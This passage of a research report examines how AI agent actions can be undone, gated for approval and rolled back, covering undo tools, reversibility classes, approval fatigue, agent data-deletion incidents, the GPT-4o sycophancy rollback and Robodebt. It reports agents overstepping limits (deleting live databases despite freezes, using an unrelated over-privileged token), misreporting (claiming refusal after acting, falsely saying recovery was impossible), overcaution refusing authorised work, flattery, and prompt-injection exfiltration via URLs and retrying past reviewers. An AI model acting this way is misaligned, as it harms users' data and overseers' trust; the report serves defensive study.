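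The same trade-off arises with an agent's long-term memory. *ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) saves a snapshot of the whole memory every time the agent stores something. A user can ask in ordinary words to undo a change, and the software searches short descriptions of past versions for the one she probably means. It then restores the entire memory to that version, and the agent is supposed to answer as if it had learned nothing since. This suits a user who wants to discard everything after a certain point. But if she told the agent about a house move in March and an allergy in April, and now wants it to forget only the move, it will forget the allergy too. Google's managed memory service can restore a single entry instead, which would keep the allergy but could leave other entries that refer to the new address.

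### Undo commands that leave something behind

A standard undo command may not restore everything, even when nobody else has touched the agent's work. Waghmare and Sufi found that a documented way to undo a Git commit normally restored everything they measured, but failed when the agent had committed in the middle of a merge, which combines two lines of work. During a merge, Git keeps markers that record what it is combining. The undo brought back the branch, the files and the changes selected for the next commit, but not the markers, so the next commit would look like an ordinary one, with no record of the merge.

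They also found smaller gaps in Git and SQLite. Git lets a user select one version of a file for the next commit while a newer version sits on disk. If an agent cancelled that selection and then selected the file again, Git picked up the newer version. In SQLite, deleting a table with automatic row numbering left behind an empty internal table. SQLite's rollback command could not undo an update, because the agent's tool had already made the change final. The software could restore the old value only if it had saved that value beforehand.

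Closing a browser tab can also destroy work, such as a half-written message in a web form. In three browsers, Waghmare and Sufi closed tabs containing drafts and then used the browser's function for reopening a closed tab.

| How the page kept the draft | Chromium | Firefox | Safari |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text box, no saving | Recovered | Recovered | Lost |
| Saved only for the browsing session | Recovered | Recovered | Lost |
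| Saved on the computer after every change | Recovered | Recovered | Recovered |
| Saved on the computer after the first edit only | Recovered | Recovered | First edit only |
| Formatted-text editor, no saving | Lost | Lost | Lost |

Opening the page's address again, instead of reopening the tab, recovered the full draft only if the page had saved every change on the computer. The same was true after restarting Chromium or Firefox. When the browser restarted with a different user profile, every draft was lost. Safari's different results may not be due to the browser itself, because the researchers operated Safari through its normal desktop interface and controlled the other two by software.

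Waghmare and Sufi chose all these cases to test particular claims about recovery, and their simulated colleagues never edited at the same moment as an undo. The trials therefore show how an undo can fail, but not how often it does in real offices. They also show that a tool's name, such as "close tab", is not enough to tell whether its effect is reversible, because that depends on the page, the browser and how the agent tries to go back.

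## Experiments in sorting actions by reversibility before they run

An agent's work is much harder to undo once other people have seen it or built on it, so several teams have tried to identify hard-to-reverse actions before they run. Their software lets an agent take reversible actions on its own and holds all others until a person approves them. For example, an insurer's claims agent could read files and change a claim's status by itself, but an adjuster would have to approve a denial letter before it was sent. This works only if someone can tell in advance which actions are reversible, and if the adjuster reads what she is approving.

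### Five classes of action

Waghmare and Sufi sort each call that an agent makes to a tool into one of five classes.

| Class | What recovery takes | Example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing | Listing the changes selected for a Git commit | Go ahead |
| R1, restorable | The agent can put back the exact earlier state, and no outsider has seen the change | Making a Git commit | Go ahead, then notify |
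| R2, compensable | A further action leads to an acceptable state at a known, limited cost | Creating a database table | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget |
| R3, hard to recover | A person or outside process has to help, or the effort has no clear limit | Closing a browser tab | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall the effect or make up for it | Running a command that changes a SQLite database | Never without approval |

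If a call has several effects, the worst one determines its class. An unclassified tool counts as R4. A tool's class can also depend on how the agent uses it. For example, a file editor drops to R0 when the agent asks only for a preview.

The classes don't measure how bad a mistake would be. A $4 million payment that the bank will return for a small fee is R2, while a thank-you note sent to the wrong customer is R4. An insurer would therefore also need a spending limit.

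### Whether the labels are right

Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting agents to tools. They put 62% of the tools in R0, 21% in R4, and only 9% in R1 and R2 together. These are shares of tools and don't reflect how often agents use them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reported that 0.8% of the actions it examined were irreversible.

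Developers can already attach safety hints to their tools, such as whether a tool only reads data, whether it can destroy something, and whether it deals with the outside world. Waghmare and Sufi translated these hints into their own classes for 481 tools, and for 118 of them the result differed from the class in their registry. In 61 cases, the difference would change whether the software asks a person for approval. Twenty of those tools would need approval only under the registry's classes, including ten that their developers described as read-only but that are irreversible according to the registry. The other 41 would need approval only under the hints.

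A disagreement with the registry doesn't show which side is wrong, and the registry is a draft written with AI assistance. Sufi reviewed 150 of its entries and rated 148. Sufi's ratings matched the registry on 75 tools (50.7%), were higher on 67 and lower on six. The review was hardly independent, because Sufi is one of the registry's authors and approved 139 of the ratings in batches after an AI system proposed them. In at least one case, the AI system overlooked that a tool could write to a file.

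The overall match is low partly because the review deliberately included every R1 and R2 tool. Sufi's ratings agreed with 28 of the 34 sampled R0 labels and 30 of the 34 R4 labels. If the sampled tools are typical of their classes, the match across the whole registry would be about 74%. But the review confirmed only one of the 31 R1 labels and rated the other 30 higher. Wrong R1 labels do the most damage, since an agent may make an R1 change and tell people afterwards. Some of the disagreement came from different assumptions about whether an outsider might have seen the change and who could reverse it.

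### Replaying recorded runs

Waghmare and Sufi applied such a gate to 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet to see which actions it would hold. Of these runs, 1,209 were ordinary work. In the other 949, the benchmark's designers had planted malicious instructions in material the agent would read, an attack called prompt injection. The attack succeeded in 47 runs, and the researchers could identify the action responsible in 29 of them.

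Their gate includes a session guard. Once an agent has read any data, the guard treats every call that could send data out as R4, unless the destination is on an approved list.

| Rule | Harmful actions held (of 29) | Approval requests in ordinary runs |
|---|---|---|
| Hold only high-severity actions | 9 | 1,087 |
| Hold everything that writes | 18 | 1,895 |
| Reversibility classes with session guard | 29 | 1,904 |
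| The same, with web reading as an ordinary read | 18 | 1,891 |

The gain of 11 over the simple read/write rule comes entirely from how the gate treats web pages. Fetching a page looks like reading, but it also sends a request to someone else's server. An agent that has read a private message could leak it by putting the text into the web address. The read/write rule lets such a request through, but the session guard holds it. When Waghmare and Sufi classed web visits as ordinary reads, the gate again held 18 actions.

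The rest of the sorting therefore made almost no difference in this test. With web reading classed as harmless, the five classes saved four approval requests out of 1,895. The paper reports that the replay doesn't support the hope that sorting would reduce users' burden. The agents in these benchmarks made few changes that the classes would let through. An agent that mostly edits private files might benefit more.

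### Searching for a way back

POLAR, the gate built by Kang and colleagues, searches for a way to undo a proposed change based on the situation at the moment of the call, which a fixed list of classes can't take into account. It works out the current state from the database and the agent's completed calls, and drops any recorded undo step whose conditions don't hold in that state. If the agent has proposed several calls, POLAR starts with the newest, and the weakest step sets the score for the whole sequence.

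A step that compensates without fully restoring has the score

$$\phi = w(1 - \ell)$$

where *w* is how confident the person who wrote the entry was, and *ℓ* is a number that person chose for what would be lost, such as a cancellation fee. With a confidence of 0.95 and a loss of 0.1, the score is 0.855, which passes the threshold of 0.80. With a loss of 0.2, it is 0.76, and the software refuses the call. Because only the weakest step counts, ten steps that each lose a tenth pass as easily as one. POLAR adds up the losses only when it has to choose between several acceptable routes.

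Small changes to the hand-chosen numbers can have a large effect. In one set of logged airline decisions, 36.6% included a call that met the 0.80 threshold, but only 17.6% included one that would have met 0.85.

POLAR had a mixed effect on task scores, and a further test suggests that the search for an undo sequence may not be behind the improvements. Kang and colleagues ran a version that accepted only exact inverses. The airline's tools have none, since rebooking a cancelled flight creates a new reservation number, so this version refused nearly every change. It raised one small model's average score by 0.087, while the full method raised it by 0.080. Refusing to act can raise scores on such benchmarks. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, cite a finding that an agent giving empty responses scored 38% on τ-bench, an earlier benchmark in the same series.

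Kang and colleagues also compared POLAR with a second model that judged each proposed change in two steps. POLAR scored higher in eight of the 18 combinations of agent and setting: all six in airlines, one in retail and one in telecoms. In retail, the judge lowered the stronger agents' scores much less than POLAR did. With gpt-oss-120B, for example, the average score was 0.401 with the judge and 0.213 with POLAR. Many of the calls POLAR blocked in retail were returns and exchanges, which customers often want even though the shop can't undo them.

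The judge was adapted from a method that reasons about what the user intends, so comparing it with POLAR doesn't directly compare two ways of assessing reversibility. Kang and colleagues also wrote a prompt that asks a model to answer with one word, "reversible" or "irreversible", but the main results don't use it. Unlike the judge, POLAR needs no extra model calls.

### Acting first and refusing afterwards

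Without a gate, the insurer would have to rely on the agent to recognise when it shouldn't act. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTABSTAIN*, tested this ability in 17 models, using 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments. In each pair, the agent should go ahead with one version of the task but refuse or ask in the other, which differs by a single change, such as a missing detail or a conflicting record. The best model handled both versions correctly in 59.5% of pairs.

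In 115 of the runs where the agent should not have acted (2.6%), it acted and then told the user that it had refused. On tasks that required a change to the environment, the rate was 10.1% for GPT-5.1 and 8.6% for GPT-5.2. In one task, seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it were contradictory. The researchers used another model to judge whether a message amounted to a refusal, so some of these messages may be late warnings rather than false statements. The traveller has lost the flight in either case, and the cancellation appears in the record of tool calls even when the agent's closing message doesn't mention it.

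Agents also showed no extra caution when a task involved changing something. They refused 63.0% of those tasks and 62.0% of tasks that asked only for information. Liu and colleagues didn't separate reversible changes from irreversible ones, so agents might still treat them differently. But three models tried to transfer $5 million in tasks where they should have held back, and the transfers failed only because the simulated account didn't have enough money.

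Telling an agent to be careful can stop it from completing authorised work. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian gave seven models 120 hazardous requests and 24 that the user had authorised. Without safety instructions, GPT-4o completed 19 of the authorised requests. With instructions to check for missing information and permission, it completed one, because it kept asking for confirmation that the user had already given. The researchers then moved the checks into separate software that runs before each tool call, with another model deciding whether the user had given permission. With this setup, GPT-4o completed 22 of the authorised requests and held back on 90% of the hazardous ones, up from 53% without safety instructions. Across all seven models, the software triggered a block in 87.5% to 91% of hazardous cases and let through 75% to 92% of authorised requests.

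### How long approvals take

The approval itself takes fairly little time. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) had 80 people decide on 12 requests each. The median decision took 16.3 seconds with a plain prompt, 38.6 seconds with a full log of the agent's actions, and 33.2 seconds with a design that linked the earlier steps to their combined consequence. At 33.2 seconds each, an adjuster would need about nine hours to approve 1,000 denial letters.

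An agent may also have to wait until somebody is there to answer. In SyFI TraceLab, a collection of recorded coding sessions, the median time between an agent's response and the person's next message is about 86 seconds, but one wait in ten lasts more than about 15 minutes and one in a hundred more than 11 hours. These are ordinary replies, which take thought to write, so they are only a rough guide to approvals. For individual commands in one coding agent, SyFI TraceLab reports that the total wait around each call, including any approval, averaged no more than 1.38 seconds, but most commands probably needed no approval.

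How much a delay matters depends on what the agent is waiting to do. Holding a denial letter overnight does the policyholder little harm, but holding the payment for her plumber might harm her.

### Approving without reading

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are harmless, so this rate alone doesn't show carelessness. Anthropic therefore tested 1,053 paid participants by replacing one request in each session with an obviously dangerous command. Of these, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

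An automatic check using a model blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). People caught only six that it missed, so using both would have blocked 943. Anthropic sells the product and was explaining why it had made the automatic check the default. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, where they would have had more to lose. But these problems don't easily explain such a large gap between people and the automatic check.

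Hossain and colleagues found people more alert, perhaps because half of their requests were unsafe. In one example, an agent asks to send a file to an approved auditor. The request looks harmless unless the reviewer knows that the agent built the file from data the user had said not to share. Participants approved 55% of the unsafe requests with a plain prompt, 32.5% with the full log and 24.2% with the linked summary. The difference between the log and the summary could be due to chance, but participants with either one did much better than those with the plain prompt. They also approved slightly fewer legitimate requests.

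How much harm a gate prevents therefore depends on the person who reviews the actions it holds. Waghmare and Sufi's gate held 29 harmful actions, and the read/write rule held 18. If reviewers refused as rarely as Anthropic's testers, they would stop about four of the 29 and two or three of the 18. If they did as well as people with the linked summary, they would stop about 22 of the 29 and 14 of the 18.

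Sorting should help by leaving people with fewer requests to read, but the evidence on this is mixed. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task. One group was asked to approve each action individually. Another first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, including deleting something and spending money.

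| | Approve each action | Set rules first |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Unwanted actions blocked | 59.6% | 39.6% |
| Unwanted actions approved when asked | 40.3% | 66.8% |

The second group saw fewer requests but approved a larger share of the unwanted ones, including the permanent deletion of a work timesheet. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because people who had chosen "never" for a kind of action weren't asked about it, and Yan assigned some of the later participants directly to the second group. Eighteen requests may also be too few to tire anyone. But the result doesn't support the idea that people read requests more carefully when they get fewer of them.

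Many users avoid approval requests altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the request showed a command without making its effect clear. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that requests should show whether the user could recover from the action, but none of these experiments tested that.

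Replacing the person with a model makes decisions inconsistent again. When Yan had a model label ten difficult tools ten times each, the label for the type of action changed between runs for five of them. Cursor, a company that makes a coding agent, looked for cases in which its automatic reviewer allowed an action in six runs and blocked it in four. If each attempt were independent, an agent that tried such an action up to three times would get it through 94% of the time. Anthropic's system returns to asking the user after three blocks in a row, but at those odds three attempts would all be blocked only 6% of the time. A fixed list like Waghmare and Sufi's gives the same label every time, even if the label is wrong.

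People may review more carefully when a request covers a whole decision. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of individual permission requests, though some of those rejections probably reflect taste more than caution. An adjuster who sees the proposed denial beside the plumber's report might notice that the pipe burst in a single night, but she would have no chance to if she were asked only whether to send a letter.

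## Incidents in which AI systems had to be rolled back

Researchers have tested undo and approval mechanisms mostly on simulated systems or spare copies of data. Several people have since reported that agents deleted their live data, and their accounts describe which recovery methods were available and whether they worked. OpenAI carried out a different kind of rollback in April 2025 when it withdrew a ChatGPT update, because it replaced a model and had no data to restore.

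### Replit, July 2025

Replit is a service for building apps by telling an agent what you want. Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software businesses, spent nine days building an app with it. According to The Stack (2025), the agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. The agent could change the app's live data because the preview and live versions shared a single database. SaaStr admits that nobody there had expected this.

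The agent deleted that database, which held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. Lemkin had ordered a freeze on all changes and, by SaaStr's count, had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent attributed the deletion to panic over empty query results. This explanation is weak evidence of the cause because the model generated it after the event.

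Lemkin could have undone the deletion from the start. Replit saves checkpoints of each app, and its quick-start guide already explained that restoring one also reverts the database. But the agent told him that it had destroyed every version and that rollback didn't cover databases. He later posted that "the rollback did work" (LatestLY, 2025). SaaStr points out that the agent had no access to Replit's backup documentation and that its false answer nearly prevented the recovery.

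Going back to a checkpoint on Replit also discards the user's own later edits and the conversation with the agent, so anyone who wants to find out what went wrong should copy the conversation first.

Replit's chief executive confirmed the deletion, and the company began giving apps separate test and live databases. Both sides agree that the agent deleted the data and that the data was later restored, so those facts are solid. The exact sequence of events is less certain because Lemkin didn't publish all his prompts. The Stack also doubts that a project built so quickly should be called a production system.

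### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings and payments. It kept its data with Railway, a cloud host. On April 24, 2026, the date given in AI Incident Database's *Railway API*, the company was using the coding tool Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6 for a routine job in a test environment. The company's founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, gives this sequence:

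1. The agent ran into login details that didn't match and set out to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the storage disk behind a database.
2. It looked for an access token, which works like a password for software, and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses.
3. The token also had the power to delete volumes, including live ones.
4. With a single request, the agent deleted the live database and the backups that Railway kept on the same volume. This took nine seconds.

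Crane writes that every Railway token had full powers. In Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed but concedes that the easiest way to get a token gave it more access than the job needed.

The next morning, customers came to collect their cars and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the firms rebuild newer bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the rest.

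On April 27, Crane posted that Railway had recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data back* (2026) reports that it was recovered "apparently in full", and Abdelwahab writes that PocketOS has all its data back. He also explains that Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site even for customers who haven't set up backups, though he doesn't say outright that the data came from those backups.

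Other reports still treat the loss as permanent. *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* (Jacobs, 2026) describes the last three months of data as gone, and OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry, lists "significant data loss". Both match what Crane wrote before the recovery. The later accounts are better evidence, especially since Crane had little reason to flatter Railway after attacking it in public and contacting lawyers. But neither he nor Abdelwahab describes any check that the restored data was complete, or explains how PocketOS combined it with the bookings that rental firms had re-entered in the meantime.

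### The same request, with a different outcome

Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another Railway customer sent the same kind of request and deleted the wrong volume. In *Postgress volume lost*, antjanlaban (2026) asked on Railway's forum whether any snapshot survived. An employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent. The thread doesn't show whether anyone looked for a disaster backup. If Railway had one, somebody could have restored the customer's data.

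How data disappears also matters. The table combines Abdelwahab's account with replies in two other forum threads, *Production Data Loss* and docrocket-mad's *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*.

| How a Railway customer loses the data | Way back |
|---|---|
| Deletes the volume on Railway's website | 48 hours to cancel |
| Deletes it through the programming interface, before the PocketOS case | None promised |
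| Deletes it through the programming interface, since then | 48 hours to cancel |
| Wipes the volume without deleting it | None |
| Deletes tables with a command inside the database | Only the customer's own backups |

docrocket-mad, who had lost a business's bookings and financial records in the last of these ways, asked for the same help as PocketOS. The reply was that Railway's safeguards cover the loss of a volume but not a valid command inside a working database. The customer accepted this but complained that Railway's account of the PocketOS recovery had suggested wider protection. An insurer whose claims agent can delete records should therefore ask its host about each way of deleting them, and not only whether backups exist.

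### Claude Opus 5, July 2026

In late July 2026, a Reddit user called Alone_Ad_3375 was reworking a personal website that compares software tools. Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that the developer connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the live database and let it run commands and repair the database's structure on its own.

Within ten minutes, the agent had emptied the database with "prisma migrate diff", a harmless-sounding command that works out how two versions of a database's structure differ. Prisma, the tool behind it, can use a scratch copy called a shadow database for this. Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, explains that Prisma wipes the shadow database at the start of every run without asking. The agent had entered the live database's address as the shadow database's, so all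 22 tables lost their contents, including user accounts, reviews and almost 130 entries on tools. Two tables disappeared altogether because Prisma rebuilt the structure from an old plan that didn't include them. A gate that sorted commands by name would probably have classed this one as a comparison and allowed it.

The agent then stopped and told the developer that it had destroyed the database. According to Rambler's *ИИ Claude удалил всю базу данных разработчика уже через 10 минут использования*, the developer recovered 96 pages with another model's help and had no backup for 21. Software had generated those pages, so the developer could generate them again. Visitors' reviews couldn't be regenerated, and neither Antipov nor Rambler makes clear whether they were recovered. The site had almost no users.

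Only one person's account supports the claim that the event happened. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) lists three reports, but these are the Reddit post and two write-ups, one of which dates the loss to early August, even though Antipov had covered it before then. The mechanism is better supported, because Madden, writing on Prisma's own blog, cites what is evidently the same case and agrees that one address in the wrong field can erase a live database.

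### A television season, October 2026

The Swedish channel TV4 postponed a season of the reality show *The Challenge* from November 22 to 2027 because the finished edit had disappeared. Anonymous sources told the newspaper Aftonbladet that the production company, Mastiff, had given an AI agent access to its server and that the agent deleted the season, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show* reports that Aftonbladet put the loss at several hundred days of work.

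TV4 denies that AI was responsible. The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge* describes how its statements changed. The channel first said it knew nothing about an AI agent. Its programme director then said that no AI agent had acted on its own and that the main problem was a failed backup at Mastiff. TV4 later announced that, according to its inquiry, "the human factor" was to blame, not AI. Observator News' *Un sezon întreg al unui reality-show, pierdut înainte de premieră* also reports the denial.

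TV4 has kept the details of its inquiry private, and both companies have an interest in how the story makes them look. Still, a named official and an inquiry contradict the anonymous sources, so deletion by an agent is unconfirmed. There is better evidence that the backup failed. The raw footage survived, so the editors can remake the season but can't restore their finished edit.

### What recurs

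Two of the companies that lost data, PocketOS and DataTalks.Club, lost their backups too. DataTalks.Club is an online course platform whose founder, Alexey Grigorev, let Claude Code run Terraform, a tool that creates and removes cloud infrastructure. In early 2026, the agent deleted the platform's database, which held 2.5 years of homework and projects, along with its automatic backups. Grigorev restored the data with help from his cloud provider, AWS. Hindustan Times' *Claude AI wipes German founder’s production database, Indian-origin peer slams ‘childish’ prompt* quotes him as saying that he had never fully tested whether he could restore the data.

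A backup is valuable because it seldom fails at the same time as the original. Suppose that in any year there is a 1% chance of losing the data and, independently, a 1% chance that the backup is unusable. The chance of losing both is 1 in 10,000. If whatever destroys the data always destroys the backup as well, the chance of losing both rises to 1 in 100.

The agents also had far more access than their tasks required. PocketOS's token was meant for web addresses, and Alone_Ad_3375's agent could have done much of its work on a copy. In the Replit, PocketOS and Opus 5 cases, no reliable barrier separated test data from live data. Crane quotes the PocketOS agent as writing that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. A command that is routine on a test copy can be disastrous on live data, so software that approves commands has to check where each one will run.

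Written instructions didn't stop the agents. Lemkin had warned the agent eleven times, and PocketOS had project rules against destructive commands. Madden adds that some tools' error messages include the option that overrides a safety check, and an agent trying to finish its task may use it.

A delay before deletion would probably have saved PocketOS a weekend of disruption. Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes, so 48 hours would have been ample. But a delay needs to apply to every way of deleting, since the PocketOS agent bypassed the delay on Railway's website by using the programming interface. Railway now blocks AI agents from running a command for deleting files, but the block covers only that command.

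People disagree about whom to blame. Crane mainly faults Cursor and Railway, and Madden faults database tools. Varunram Ganesh, another founder, said of the DataTalks.Club case that Grigorev had told Claude to destroy something and it had done so. These explanations are compatible. At PocketOS, a token with narrower permissions, a delay before deletion, a separate backup the company could reach, or an agent that asked first would each have prevented most of the harm. Humans can make the same mistake, as antjanlaban reported doing.

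The first reports of a loss also tend to overstate it. Lemkin and Crane both had reason to think at first that data was permanently lost, but both got it back. Neither agent was a reliable source on whether recovery was possible. The Replit agent said rollback would not work, and the PocketOS agent called deleting a volume the most irreversible action possible. An operator should check with the provider before believing an agent's claim that data is unrecoverable, and before writing anything new to the affected disk.

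### Rolling back a model

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes OpenAI's rollback of an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, which around 500 million people were using each week. OpenAI released the update on April 24 and 25, 2025. The updated model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI says the effects included validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions.

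OpenAI traced the problem to a combination of training changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its standard test results had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway.

Recovery was straightforward because the earlier version still existed. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday, April 27, to reduce the problem quickly, and began restoring the old model the next day. The rollback took about 24 hours and returned new conversations to the earlier model.

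Returning ChatGPT to the old model doesn't undo what the new one told people. Suppose somebody asked on Saturday whether to quit her job, and the new model praised her courage. By Wednesday, ChatGPT might give her more balanced advice, but she may already have resigned, and she could withdraw her resignation only if her employer agreed. If she continues the same conversation, the old model also receives Saturday's praise as part of its input. OpenAI could at most have compensated people, for example by reviewing the conversations from those days and contacting anyone who had received dangerous advice.

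OpenAI's account describes the company's mistakes in detail and includes the testers' warning. But it is the company's own version of events, and it has no estimate of how many people acted on the model's answers.

### What incident reports can't show

These cases don't show how often agents destroy data. Ten reported deletions could come from ten thousand agent sessions or ten billion, which would imply very different risks. They also don't show that Claude is more dangerous than other models. The agents at Replit, PocketOS, DataTalks.Club and the comparison website all ran on Claude, but developers may use it for more of this work. *Critical Bug Report*, an unconfirmed post on Google's forum, describes a similar wipe with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

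The reports are an even worse guide to how often undo works, because few people post about a mistake they reversed in two minutes. Suppose agents wrongly delete data 1,000 times, and the owners quickly undo 900 of the deletions. If 1% of those owners and 30% of the other 100 write about it, only nine of the 39 reports will describe a quick recovery. Readers would see a recovery rate of 23% when the real one is 90%. The reports could instead overstate the recovery rate if companies that lose data for good prefer to keep quiet.

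Providers' logs could help with this, but more reports of the same kind wouldn't solve it. Railway, for example, now holds deleted volumes for 48 hours, so it could count how many deletions its customers cancel. Where it can recognise an agent's requests, it could also compare those deletions with the ones people make themselves.

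## Automated decisions about people and money, and the law on reversing them

People on benefits can't choose whether to use the software that assesses them, unlike PocketOS and the other companies whose agents deleted data, and many don't have the money to wait years for a correction. Courts and official inquiries have examined serious failures in two benefit systems, Robodebt in Australia and MiDAS in Michigan, and a US regulator has examined the failure of an automated system at the trading firm Knight Capital. All three systems ran largely on rules that people had written, so they were far more repeatable than the insurer's claims agent.

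### Robodebt

In Australia, many benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight. From July 2015 to November 2019, the federal government used an automated system, known as Robodebt, to find people who had earned more than they reported. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) sets out the calculation:

1. The system took a person's income for the year from tax records.
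2. It divided that income evenly among the year's fortnights.
3. It compared the average with what the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits.
4. If the average was higher, the person got a chance to prove that the original report was right.
5. Without that proof, the government demanded repayment.

Suppose somebody earns $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and correctly reports no income for the other 13 fortnights. The system divides her annual income of $13,000 evenly across the year, which gives $500 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $100 a fortnight, the system calculates an overpayment of $200 for each of the 13 fortnights she was out of work. It bills her for $2,600 although she owes nothing, and running it again produces the same figure.

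In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the Federal Court of Australia found that the government had unlawfully demanded at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. It had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Many people had trouble finding payslips and bank statements from years earlier. Some of the 433,000 may have owed something, since the government argued that four of the six lead claimants had been overpaid. But the government had no legal basis for the method it used to calculate debts.

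| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2015 | The system starts |
| January 2017 | The government pauses it after public criticism |
| April 2017 | The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, concludes that it follows the law, and it resumes |
| By May 30, 2017 | A tribunal has rejected income averaging in about 29 decisions |
| September 2019 | The government's own senior lawyer advises that averaging breaks the law |
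| November 2019 | The government concedes a test case and stops relying on averages alone |
| July 2020 | Refunds begin |

The 29 tribunal decisions are the most troubling entry. Some people successfully contested their debts, but each decision corrected only one debt and left the rule in place. The government neither followed the decisions nor appealed against them. An appeal would have let a court settle the question for everybody.

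Some officials also concealed what they knew. In 2023, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry, found that the 2015 proposal to Cabinet had left out both the income averaging and the legal advice against it. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one by misleading colleagues preparing that proposal and the other by misleading the Ombudsman in 2017. It referred neither official for prosecution because it lacked enough admissible evidence.

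### What the refunds restored

The first refunds came five years after the first debts because the government was slow to accept that it had to repay the money. Once refunds began, it returned A$707.9 million, or 94% of what it had collected, in about four months.

A refund doesn't make up for years without the money. Under the 2021 settlement, the government agreed to pay another A$112 million, divided mainly according to how much it had taken from each person and for how long. After the legal costs approved at the time, that averages about A$260 for each of the 394,000 eligible people.

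The claimants' lawyers appealed against this settlement in September 2024. The court approved a further A$475 million on June 23, 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that about 125,000 registered claimants will share it, an average of A$3,800 each. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) had said that anyone who didn't register by March 6, 2026 would get nothing, so a person who had moved house or stopped opening government letters could miss out.

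A settlement cannot undo some of the harm. People told the court about serious anxiety, shame at being called welfare cheats, and contemplating suicide. One woman said her son had killed himself after the government demanded that he repay a debt she says he did not owe.

### MiDAS

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, decided whether people who had claimed unemployment benefits had committed fraud. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases between late 2013 and mid-2015. The state reviewed some of these cases and found that 93% of the fraud findings in them were wrong.

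The 93% error rate, often quoted for the whole system, covers only cases that the computer decided without human help. Staff had played some part in about 28,000 others. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives results for 14,454 of these, of which the agency had overturned 6,872, or 47.5%. If the remaining cases followed the same pattern, about two thirds of all the findings were wrong. The error rate was lower, though still very high, when staff were involved, but the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways.

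One cause was wage averaging, much as in Australia. In 72% of the staff-assisted cases that the agency overturned, it had averaged wages that employers reported by the quarter. Someone who earned $3,900 in the first month of a quarter and then lost her job would appear to have earned $300 in each of the quarter's 13 weeks, including the weeks when she claimed benefits.

Another cause was missing data. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* describes records suggesting that a data import fault often left the system without some of the information it needed.

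The accused also had difficulty defending themselves, since it is hard to produce the right payslip without knowing which week is in dispute. A state audit in April 2016 found that the agency needed to explain its accusations better, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016), which also reports penalties of tens of thousands of dollars against innocent people.

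The agency stopped letting the computer decide fraud cases alone in August 2015. It reviewed the computer-only cases in 2016 and expected to finish the others by the end of July 2017. Those affected had waited nearly nine years for a settlement (University of Michigan, 2024), and repaying their fines could not undo the years they spent under a false finding of fraud.

Replacing the software was also slow. In a letter to the state auditor, the agency's director acknowledged the 93% error rate and wrote that work on a $78 million replacement had begun only the year before (Dale, 2023).

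### Whether repeatability helped to correct the errors

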